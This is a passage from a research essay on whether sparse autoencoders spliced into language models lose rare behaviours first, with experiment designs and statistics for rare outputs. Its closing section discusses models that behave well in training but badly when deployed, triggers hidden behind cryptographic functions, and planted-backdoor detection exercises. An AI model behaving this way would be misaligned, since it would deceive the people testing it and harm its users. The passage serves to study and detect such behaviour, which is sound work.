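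In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found a similar split using a different method. They ranked components of a model's weights by the curvature of the loss as each component changes, then removed those with low curvature. Fact recall and arithmetic got worse, but logical reasoning and answering questions from a supplied text did not. The researchers take this as evidence that facts and arithmetic rely on narrowly used structures. Because their edit targets such structures, the result doesn't show whether a less selective approximation would remove them first.

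### Obscure facts can outlast well-known ones

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) compared how well compressed models retain common and rare facts. They applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions grouped by the popularity of their subjects. For each group, they divided accuracy after compression by accuracy before compression.

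By this measure, the compressed models retained obscure facts better than well-known ones in almost every combination of model and method. The differences were small for 4-bit quantisation and largest when pruning removed a fixed number of weights from every small block. In that case, retention of obscure facts was 23 to 40 percentage points above the overall figure, and retention of well-known facts was 4 to 14 points below it. The compressed models still answered more questions about well-known subjects correctly, because the original models had scored about 30 points higher on those than on obscure ones.

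Guessing could explain part of this. Suppose a model guesses 10% of the answers correctly in both groups, perhaps because many of the people in the questions are politicians. Its accuracy is 15% on obscure subjects and 45% on well-known ones, so it knows 5% and 35% of the answers. If compression destroys half of the knowledge in each group and doesn't affect the guesses, accuracy falls to 12.5% and 27.5%. The model keeps 83% of its original accuracy on obscure subjects and 61% on well-known ones, although it lost half of its knowledge of both.

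There is also a selection effect, because compression can only remove facts the model learned, and the intact model never learned most of the obscure ones. The few it did learn may be ones that its training text repeated or that fit a familiar pattern. Wu and colleagues found a less consistent order on a second set of questions, called Head-to-Tail. Their results are good evidence against a general rule that compression erases rare facts first, but weaker evidence that it erases common facts first.

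The result also depends on what counts as knowing something rare. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that small models still write rare words after aggressive quantisation but can no longer define them. It argues that this needn't conflict with the PopQA result, because word frequency differs from subject popularity and because models with 8 or 9 billion parameters were robust in its own tests too. A spliced model might similarly write "marmoset" in the right place but be unable to say what a marmoset is, and a test that scored only the prediction of the word would miss this loss.

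### Rare latents in pruned models

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained SAEs on three small models before and after pruning. They counted a latent as surviving if the SAE trained after pruning had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction. In Llama 3.2 1B with 30% of the weights removed, 96% of the rarest fifth of latents survived, compared with 57% of the most frequently active fifth. The tendency for rarer latents to survive more often was strong in 15 of 17 conditions.

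The SAEs' starting values may explain this result, which seems to contradict the rare-first view. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different starting values shared fewer than 4% of their latents, while SAEs for intact and lightly pruned models often matched on 50% to 80%. The higher overlap would make sense if the matching pairs had started from the same values. A latent that seldom fires gets little training, so it could match across both SAEs because it had hardly moved from its starting direction. Borobia and colleagues also found that latents with a close match had no more effect on the model's output than latents without one.

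*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that Duan used a fixed SAE to study Gemma-2-2B and found that 7-bit quantisation degraded 18.7% of the active features, even though the model predicted text slightly better on average than before.

### Answers that change while accuracy holds

Compression can change many individual answers without changing the average score much. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared quantised models with the originals on seven tests. Accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers were what they call flips, changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

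Flips in the two directions nearly balance, even though there are more ways to be wrong than right, because models give their wrong answers a smaller lead in probability over the next option. On MMLU, the exam questions described earlier, Llama 2 70B's top option led the next by 0.76 on average when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One form of 4-bit quantisation accordingly changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

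Suppose the model originally got 60 of every 100 questions right. It would lose 3 right answers and change about 5.3 wrong ones. If 3 of those 5.3 changed to the right option, accuracy would stay the same. That share is higher than the one in three expected from a random choice among the other options, but a model's second choice is often better than random.

Flips were more common on harder tests. On a set of multi-step school maths problems, 12% to 30% of answers flipped, compared with 2% to 4% on trivia questions. This suggests that recall of facts is not always the most fragile ability. A calculation with several steps gives a small error more chances to change the answer.

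*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) supports the idea that compression mostly flips predictions that were already close calls. The share of predictions whose top choice changed nearly equalled the average total variation, the amount of probability that compression moved between tokens. If compression moved 3% of the probability on average, about 3% of top choices changed. Adding random noise to the original model's token scores reproduced this ratio to within 4%. We can therefore predict how many answers will flip from the original model's margins and the size of the disturbance, without knowing which abilities are rare.

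### Skills in order of use

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the best theoretical reason to expect a weaker model to lack rare skills. Its hypothesis is that knowledge comes in indivisible units, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill. "Quantization" in the title refers to these units, not to storing weights in fewer bits.

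Models learn the most useful quanta first. If every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount whenever a prediction needs it, the most useful ones are simply the most often needed. The theory supposes that the $k$th most common quantum is needed on a share of predictions

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

A model that has learned the first $n$ quanta then has a loss of about

$$L_n = L_\infty + A\,n^{-\alpha}$$

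where $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain after learning every quantum, and $A$ is a constant. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model with a tenth of the parameters has a tenth of the quanta.

Michaud and colleagues measured $\alpha$ at about 0.083 for the Pythia models. At that value, losing nine-tenths of the quanta raises the reducible part of the loss by only 21%. If a large model had a million quanta and a smaller one lacked 900,000 of them, those missing quanta would together be needed on about 6% of predictions. This calculation expresses Bushnaq's illustration of losing 95% of a model's circuits in precise mathematical form.

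The prediction for less *compute* is milder. In the theory, the number of quanta a model learns in $S$ training steps grows as $S^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, so a tenth of the steps would leave about 12% of them. A developer with a tenth of the compute would do better to reduce both model size and training length, which would leave about a third of the quanta by the same formulas. A model trained with a tenth of the original compute, matching the loss of the spliced GPT-4, would therefore lack roughly the rarest two-thirds of the original's quanta.

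On an artificial task with 500 subtasks of very different frequencies, networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. They mastered each one fairly suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. Real language models fit this pattern less well, because the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes. This suggests that most predictions draw on several quanta, so losing one rare skill might make many predictions slightly worse instead of ruining a few.

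Frequency alone may not determine the order. Michaud and colleagues treat quanta as independent, but acknowledge that some may depend on others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn component tasks before the composite tasks that use them, so a model could learn a common but complicated skill after a rare, simple one. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) argues that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency only under plain gradient descent, which makes the 12% figure doubtful for models trained with other methods.

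### Equal loss does not mean equal skills

Even if the theory is right about smaller models, a spliced model with the same loss may lack different skills. In the theory's terms, removing one quantum needed on 1% of predictions raises the loss as much as removing 1,000 quanta that are each needed on one prediction in 100,000. A smaller model lacks the rare quanta because learning them would have reduced its loss least. An SAE is instead trained to reduce squared error, so a common skill that relies on a weak signal in the activations could suffer before a rare skill that relies on a strong one.

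GPT-2 small failed on the Children's Book Test with an SAE in an early layer, apparently because the SAE was trained on short passages. A smaller model trained on passages of ordinary length wouldn't have that weakness, even if its average loss were just as high.

Another reason pruning is a poor guide to splicing is that it removes weights, which a splice leaves in place. Jin and colleagues found that removing 60% of the weights in one model's feed-forward layers harmed fact recall much more than removing 60% of those in its attention layers, which suggests that feed-forward layers store many of the facts. After a splice, if the reconstruction still identifies Ashby-de-la-Zouch, later layers can look up its county as before.

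Pruned models kept their ability to answer from a passage long after their recall of facts had declined, but models with a sparse autoencoder spliced in might lose both abilities together. If the reconstruction fails to distinguish Ashby from Melton Mowbray, a passage about the two towns may not help, because the model has to match the name in the question to the name in the passage, and the splice may have distorted both.

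The analogy partly holds. Averages can hide uneven damage whatever its cause, so the 170 ImageNet classes are a good reason to be cautious about splice scores. Answers the model only narrowly preferred should also be the first to change under any small disturbance. The splicing tests on LAMBADA fit this, since they showed no strong tendency for the same questions to fail at every layer. Narrow preferences can't explain severe damage, as in Llama-3-8B with an SAE at layer 4, where over 99% of top choices changed.

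The pruning method that Jin and colleagues used resembles SAE training in that it keeps each layer's output close to the original in squared distance, averaged over sample text, so common inputs count most. When Wu and colleagues tested the same method on PopQA, obscure facts generally kept a larger share of their original accuracy than well-known facts did. Unless guessing accounts for the whole difference, averaging of this kind doesn't by itself guarantee that rare abilities go first.

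## What tests would show which behaviours go first?

None of the studies described so far varies how common a behaviour is while holding its difficulty fixed. An experiment that did so could distinguish between the competing explanations, because they predict different things about which behaviours fail first and what would restore them.

### What each explanation predicts

In the table, "realistic noise" means a random disturbance the same size as the SAE's error, built from differences between real activations, as in Lee and Heimersheim's experiments.

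| Explanation | What fails first | More latents, same L0 | More examples in the SAE's training text | Realistic noise instead of the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare features have no latent | Behaviours that need a rare feature | Rare behaviours recover | They recover, perhaps at the expense of others | Rare behaviours do no worse than common ones |
| Error affects every token | Rare and common behaviours fail together | Little change | Little change | Rare and common behaviours fail together |
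| The training text has a gap | Behaviours missing from that text, however often the model uses them | Little change | They recover | Missing behaviours do no worse than others |
| Any disturbance flips close calls | Behaviours with narrow margins, rare or common | Fewer failures, but narrow margins still go first | Fewer failures only if the error shrinks | Narrow margins go first here too |

More than one explanation can be true at once. The two that involve frequency are the hardest to tell apart, because adding examples of the behaviour to the training text should help in both cases. Adding latents should help only if the text already contains a few examples.

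The experiment also has to vary L0 and dictionary size separately. If the argument from frequency is right, shrinking the dictionary should harm rare behaviours most, while lowering L0 should harm behaviours that rely on weak signals, even if those behaviours are common.

### Choosing the behaviours

One test would use SAEs trained on web pages to study a chat model, comparing behaviours whose frequency in the web pages differs from their frequency in the model's replies. Ending a page with a copyright notice is common on the web but rare in a chat, while declining a harmful request is common in a chat but rare on the web. Closing a bracket is common in both, and completing "Ashby-de-la-" is rare in both. If the failures follow frequency in the web pages and not in the replies, the SAE's training is the likely cause. If they follow frequency in the replies, the language model may represent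 behaviours it rarely uses more weakly.

She then pairs each rare behaviour with a common one that the intact model performs about as accurately and with about the same margin between its top two predictions. Without this step, rare behaviours might fail first only because their margins were narrower. Matching isolates the effect of rarity, but most people care more about which behaviours are lost first in practice. If rare behaviours usually have narrow margins, they will usually be lost first even if rarity itself does no harm, so she should also report the order for the unmatched list.

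Even a carefully matched pair of rare and common behaviours may differ in ways a researcher hasn't measured. A stronger test sets the frequency deliberately. The researcher randomly assigns each behaviour to one of two SAEs and adds examples of it to that SAE's training text, keeping the length of the text and the number of added examples the same for both. Each behaviour is then common in one training text and rare in the other, while the language model and the test prompts stay the same. If behaviours are consistently better preserved by the SAE trained on more examples of them, that would be good evidence that training frequency matters.

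The number of behaviours matters more than the number of prompts for each, because 1,000 prompts about one English town still test knowledge of only one town. Suppose the L0 at which behaviours fail has a standard deviation of one doubling, and rare behaviours typically fail half a doubling before common ones. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 63 behaviours in each group, so a study of three or four skills would probably miss it.

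### Finding the point of failure

The researcher now needs a grid of SAEs that varies both L0 and dictionary size. He and his colleagues trained SAEs of several dictionary sizes, but only with an L0 of 80 or 160, and two values can't locate the point at which a behaviour fails. Combining six L0 values from 10 to 320, each double the last, with four dictionary sizes would require 24 SAEs for one layer.

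For each behaviour and dictionary size, she records the L0 at which the model's success rate falls to half its original value. Multiple-choice questions need an adjustment for guessing. If the intact model scores 90% on four-option questions, guessing would still score about 25%, so the halfway point is 57.5% rather than 45%. Some behaviours will survive even the lowest L0, and others will already have failed at the highest. She should record both kinds as outside the tested range, because dropping them would remove the most robust and most fragile behaviours from the comparison.

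She also needs several training runs for each setting, because the order in which behaviours disappear from a single SAE could be an accident of that run. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found a similar problem when comparing two ways of storing a model's weights in 4 bits, calibrating each on five different text samples. Changing only the sample reversed which method scored better in 5 of 8 comparisons.

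### What the controls rule out

At each setting, the researcher gives the same prompts to the intact model, the spliced model and three controls.

The intact model supplies the baseline, but she should run it twice to see how many answers change without any SAE. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, note that the same model can therefore answer differently on different hardware, or when the computer processes a request alongside different ones. They cite a study of reasoning models in which changes that should have had no effect moved accuracy by up to 9%.

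One control is to add the reconstruction error back to the spliced model. Since $\hat{h} + e = h$, the model should then behave like the intact one. If it doesn't, the researcher's code has a bug, such as attaching reconstructions to the wrong tokens. She can also restore the error on one token at a time. If the model again refuses to forge a signature when she restores the error on the word "will", she has found where the reconstruction lost the information.

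The random disturbance tests whether any error as large as the SAE's would do the same damage. Realistic noise is better here because GPT-2 small tolerates the undirected noise in Gurnee's test unusually well. The researcher should run two versions, one that gives each token noise as large as the SAE's error on that token and one that gives every token noise of the average size. If rare behaviours fail under the token-by-token noise but survive the uniform noise, they fail because the SAE makes larger errors on them. If they fail only with the SAE, the direction of the error must matter as well as its size.

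The last control is a smaller model with the same loss as the spliced one. It tests whether any model that predicts this poorly would lack the same behaviours. On the text that Delisle and Tan used, their standard SAE raises Pythia-6.9B's loss from 2.967 to 3.205 nats, while the intact Pythia-1.4B has a loss of 3.190. The spliced model therefore predicts about as well as a model with a fifth of its parameters. Testing both on the same list of behaviours would show whether they fail on the same ones, but nobody seems to have done this.

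### Judging SAEs by the model's answers

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend treating reconstruction, the recovery of known features and the preservation of behaviour as separate results. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows why. It compares a new kind of SAE with a standard one in three matched pairs, all spliced into GPT-2. On web text, the new SAEs gave a KL divergence 1% to 3% lower, which is slightly better by this measure. But on 2,048 prompts that test a very basic skill, working out which of two people receives something, the model was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate with the new SAEs.

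To find such losses, the researcher compares the two models' answers prompt by prompt. Let $b$ be the number of prompts that the intact model gets right and the spliced model gets wrong, and $c$ the number that go the other way. If splicing has no effect on accuracy, each of these $b + c$ prompts is equally likely to favour either model, like a fair coin toss. McNemar's test, in the exact one-sided form that Kübler and colleagues use, gives the probability of getting at least $b$ heads in $b + c$ tosses.

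Suppose the intact model gets 320 of 400 prompts right and the spliced model gets 304, with 28 answers changing from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, 28 or more of the 40 would be from right to wrong about 0.8% of the time. A test that treated the two scores as independent samples would give about 9% and might miss the damage, because it wouldn't account for both models answering the same prompts, mostly with the same result.

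The test set has to keep the prompts that the intact model gets wrong. Without them, every changed answer would count as a loss, and even rounding errors would look like damage.

Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing prompts that are unlikely to flip, which let them cut one large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the informative questions. The advice is sensible for checking only whether a model got worse, but it would make it hard to test whether behaviours with narrow margins fail first. A prompt is unlikely to flip when the model has a wide margin, so removing such prompts would leave mainly close calls and few wide-margin cases to compare them with.

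### Showing that a behaviour survived

A test that finds no significant damage doesn't show that a behaviour survived, because the test may have been too small. Singh recommends choosing a tolerance in advance and testing whether the true change lies within it. If a share $p$ of the answers flips and the tolerance is $t$, the number of prompts required is about

$$n \approx \frac{6.2\,p}{t^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of confirming that any change is no larger than $t$, if there was no change. With 10% of answers flipping and 50 prompts per behaviour, the tolerance $t$ can be no smaller than about 11 percentage points, so the researcher could show that a behaviour hadn't been halved, but not that it was intact.

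The same formula gives the number of prompts McNemar's test needs to detect a fall of size $t$, so it also gives the smallest fall we can detect in a single benchmark subject. On MMLU, Singh found that compression typically flipped 14% of answers. If splicing in an SAE flips as many, we can reliably detect only a fall of 9 points or more in a subject with 100 questions. The Gemma SAEs lowered overall MMLU scores by 1 to 6 points, so most differences between subjects would be too small to detect. Pooling related subjects or repeating the test with many SAEs would help.

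Answers can flip even when accuracy stays the same. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right.

A scoring rule can also make an ability look lost when it isn't. When Singh changed the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's working, accuracy on school maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, although the model's text was the same. A spliced model might still solve a problem but write the answer in a format the rule misses, so the researcher should read some of the failures before concluding that the ability has gone.

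### Loss by frequency band

The researcher can learn more from ordinary text by grouping tokens by how often they occur in the SAE's training text, then averaging the loss within each group. One group might contain tokens that occur more than once in 1,000, and another those that occur less than once in a million. Separate averages keep the results for common tokens from hiding damage to rare ones. She should also report the share of predictions in each group that got worse, because improvements in other predictions can offset them in the average.

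A researcher would have to sample roughly a billion tokens at random to find 1,000 examples of a token that occurs once in a million, so it is better to search for passages that contain it. To find rare combinations of common words, such as a forgery request, the researcher would have to sort whole prompts by topic or intention.

### Replies that are too rare to count

The measures above work when the intact model usually performs the behaviour. A rare output is much harder to study by sampling. Suppose that the model gives a certain reply with probability 0.0001. The chance of never seeing it in $n$ samples is

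$$(1 - 0.0001)^n$$

which falls to 5% at about 30,000 samples. A researcher who wants a 95% chance of seeing the reply even once therefore has to generate 30,000 replies to one prompt.

Detecting a change takes far more. If splicing halves the probability to 0.00005, the number of samples needed from each model is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.0001 + 0.00005)}{(0.0001 - 0.00005)^2} \approx 470{,}000$$

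for 80% power at the usual 5% level. She would then expect about 47 sightings from the intact model and 24 from the spliced one.

If she already knows the reply, she doesn't need to sample at all. She can give the model the prompt followed by the reply and add up the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens, $y_1$ to $y_n$:

$$\ln P(\text{reply}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(y_i \mid \text{prompt},\, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

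This takes one run through each model. A halved probability appears as a drop of 0.69, with no sampling error.

This method's weakness is that it measures only one wording. Splicing might make "I can't help with that" less likely and "I'm sorry, but no" more likely, without changing how often the model refuses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* when they measured how readily Anthropic's Claude models gave dangerous chemical or biological instructions. They could score one harmful answer, score only its most informative word, or sample many answers and check each for useful content. Sampling measures the behaviour most directly but takes the most computation. A reasonable compromise is to score several wordings for every behaviour and sample replies for a few behaviours as a check.

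### Long replies and conversation

Scoring a fixed reply also hides errors that build up, because the spliced model sees the original wording at every step instead of its own. If the two models choose the same token 99% of the time, and disagreements are independent, the chance that they agree on all 200 tokens of a reply is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

For a 90% chance of producing the same reply of about 200 tokens, the model with the SAE and the model without it would have to agree on 99.95% of tokens. With an SAE at layer 30, Llama-3-8B kept its top choice only 67% of the time, so even a ten-token reply would stay the same about 2% of the time.

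Disagreements cluster where the model's predictions are uncertain, so complete agreement is more likely than the formula suggests, because the formula treats disagreements as independent. Different wording also doesn't necessarily mean that an ability is lost. The researcher should let each model write its own reply and then judge whether the reply accomplishes the task, for instance whether it still refuses or still reaches the right total.

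She should also just talk to the spliced model, as one participant in the LessWrong thread urged. She may notice that it repeats itself or forgets the user's name, problems that prepared prompts might not test for. She shouldn't know which model she is talking to. If she identifies the model correctly in 15 of 20 conversations, she is probably not guessing, since guessing would get at least 15 right only about 2% of the time.

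However, conversation is a poor way to find the order in which behaviours are lost. Failures in common abilities come up far more often in chats than failures in rare ones, so the common abilities will seem to have gone first. Conversation is most useful for suggesting behaviours to add to the list.

### Estimating rare outputs without waiting for them

Researchers often know which reply worries them but not which prompts produce it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often a random input makes a model output a particular next token, for tokens output between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. The model always chose its most likely token, so only the inputs were random.

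Their most successful approach was importance sampling. Instead of drawing inputs $x$ from the original distribution $p$, they drew them from another distribution $q$ that makes the target token $t$ more likely, and corrected for the difference:

$$\Pr(\text{output} = t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{output} = t]\right]$$

The last factor is 1 if the model outputs $t$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model says "Ultramarine" only in reply to prompts that mention paint, that one prompt in 10,000 mentions paint, and that one in 100 of those produces the word. A researcher who samples only prompts about paint gets about ten hits in 1,000 tries. Multiplying the hit rate of 0.01 by the weight of 0.0001 gives the correct rate of one in a million. If a few prompts about parrots also produced the word, she would miss them and her estimate would be too low.

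Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't search for triggering inputs. They split each of the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to include some that produce very rare outputs. The method would be exact if the two parts were independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. It did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

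Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated these tests. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and so estimated zero, while the recombination method's estimates were too high. Their new method breaks a rare event into easier stages. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes altered copies of them, and repeats with a stricter standard. If a tenth of the population passes each of six stages, the estimate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. This method's estimates were less biased, but their errors varied more from token to token. Some of the activations it produces may not correspond to any possible text.

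These methods are not yet close to measuring what a splice does. Both studies used models with one to four layers, random strings of independently chosen tokens, and outputs of a single token. Parulekar and Liu report a spread in error between tokens of 0.6 to 3.1, apparently in powers of ten. That is a factor of at least four, while a splice that halves a probability changes it by only a factor of two. An error that was the same for the intact and spliced models would cancel when the two were compared, but splicing changes the activations that two of these methods rely on, so a researcher can't assume the errors match.

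*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) extends rare-event estimation to whole replies. It uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed request. The method draws answers from a version of the model steered towards harm, then reweights them. For most requests, 1,000 such samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. This approach is fairly well suited to comparing an intact model with a spliced one. But a reply of probability 0.0001 appears only once on average in 10,000 ordinary samples, so they are a weak check on estimates for anything that rare.

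*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model of 8 million parameters that writes children's stories produces one that is very hard to read. The method cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and tends to keep endings that make the story harder to read. It then weights the results to correct for this preference. The method needs a score that rises gradually towards the rare event. Reading difficulty provides one, but it is less clear how to score a reply's partial progress towards a behaviour such as forging a will.

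### Forecasting from a small set of prompts

Jones and colleagues extrapolate over prompts instead. They measure the probability $p$ of the unwanted behaviour for each prompt and study how the largest $p$ grows as they try more prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt should shrink as a power of the number of prompts. If the worst of 100 prompts has $-\ln p = 16$ (a probability of one in nine million) and the worst of 1,000 has 8, the worst of 10,000 should have about 4 (a probability of about 2%).

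Forecasts of misuse risk among 90,000 prompts, made from 900 prompts, came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The method fits a line to only the ten largest probabilities, so an unusual test set can skew the forecast. It also relies on later prompts resembling those in the test.

A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can give a developer advance warning, but it is too coarse to show that splicing made a behaviour half as likely. It could still reveal a large change in the worst cases. If the intact and spliced models had similar average refusal rates, but the forecast for the worst of 90,000 prompts rose from 0.1% to 20% after splicing, the SAE would have lost something that the average doesn't show.

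### Is every lost behaviour worth keeping?

Some of what a splice removes may be noise, as the commenter on Gurnee's results suggested. Two later results make this plausible. Zeng and colleagues' SAE lowered the loss on web text below that of the intact model. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) reports a similar effect for crosscoders, relatives of SAEs that learn one dictionary for two models. Inserting the reconstructions from any of the study's 48 crosscoders made a model better at calling software tools, and the improvement was almost unrelated to reconstruction error (correlation 0.08). The paper suggests that keeping only the strongest latents may discard noisy or irrelevant parts of the activation.

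The consistency across the 48 crosscoders is weaker evidence than 48 independent results would be, because they were all applied to the same model and presumably evaluated with the same test. A gain in one skill also doesn't show that the discarded parts were useless for others. For example, a model might call tools more reliably but also call them more often when it shouldn't.

The researcher can test the objection by deciding what counts as noise before she splices in the SAE. A real behaviour should persist when she rewords the prompt, while an accidental preference for one synonym over another often won't. She can check this on the intact model, without knowing what the SAE will lose. Correctness is a worse criterion, because someone looking for misbehaviour needs the SAE to preserve consistent faults.

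### Behaviours nobody has thought of

Every test so far starts from a list of behaviours, which may leave out the ones that worry safety researchers most. To find behaviours she hasn't thought to list, a researcher could run a very large collection of real conversations through the model, with and without the autoencoder spliced in. She would then rank the conversations by KL divergence and read those at the top. Many of these will be harmless, so she would need the noise controls to sort them.

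This still covers only conversations in the collection. If a behaviour doesn't occur in a million random conversations, its true rate could be as high as three in a million, with 95% confidence. Jones and colleagues write that deployed models process billions of queries a day. At one billion queries a day, a rate of three in a million would mean 3,000 occurrences daily.

A deliberately hidden behaviour is even harder to test for. Wu and Hilton discuss a model that behaves well in training and badly once deployed, and suggest testing it on inputs varied enough to include any it might receive in use. But they point out that finding a trigger can be practically impossible, as when a model responds only to one particular output of a cryptographic function. Neither random prompts nor importance sampling would find that trigger. A method that works from activations might still estimate the probability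 of the behaviour, though no one has shown this for a large language model.

Researchers can measure how often they would miss a behaviour by planting some deliberately. One team trains several models to misbehave under unusual conditions, without telling a second team what the conditions are. The second team looks for the misbehaviour using only the SAE's latents. The first team could vary how often the trigger appears in the SAE's training text to see whether the second team misses rarer behaviours more often. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arose by themselves, so the test would probably underestimate how often researchers miss the latter.
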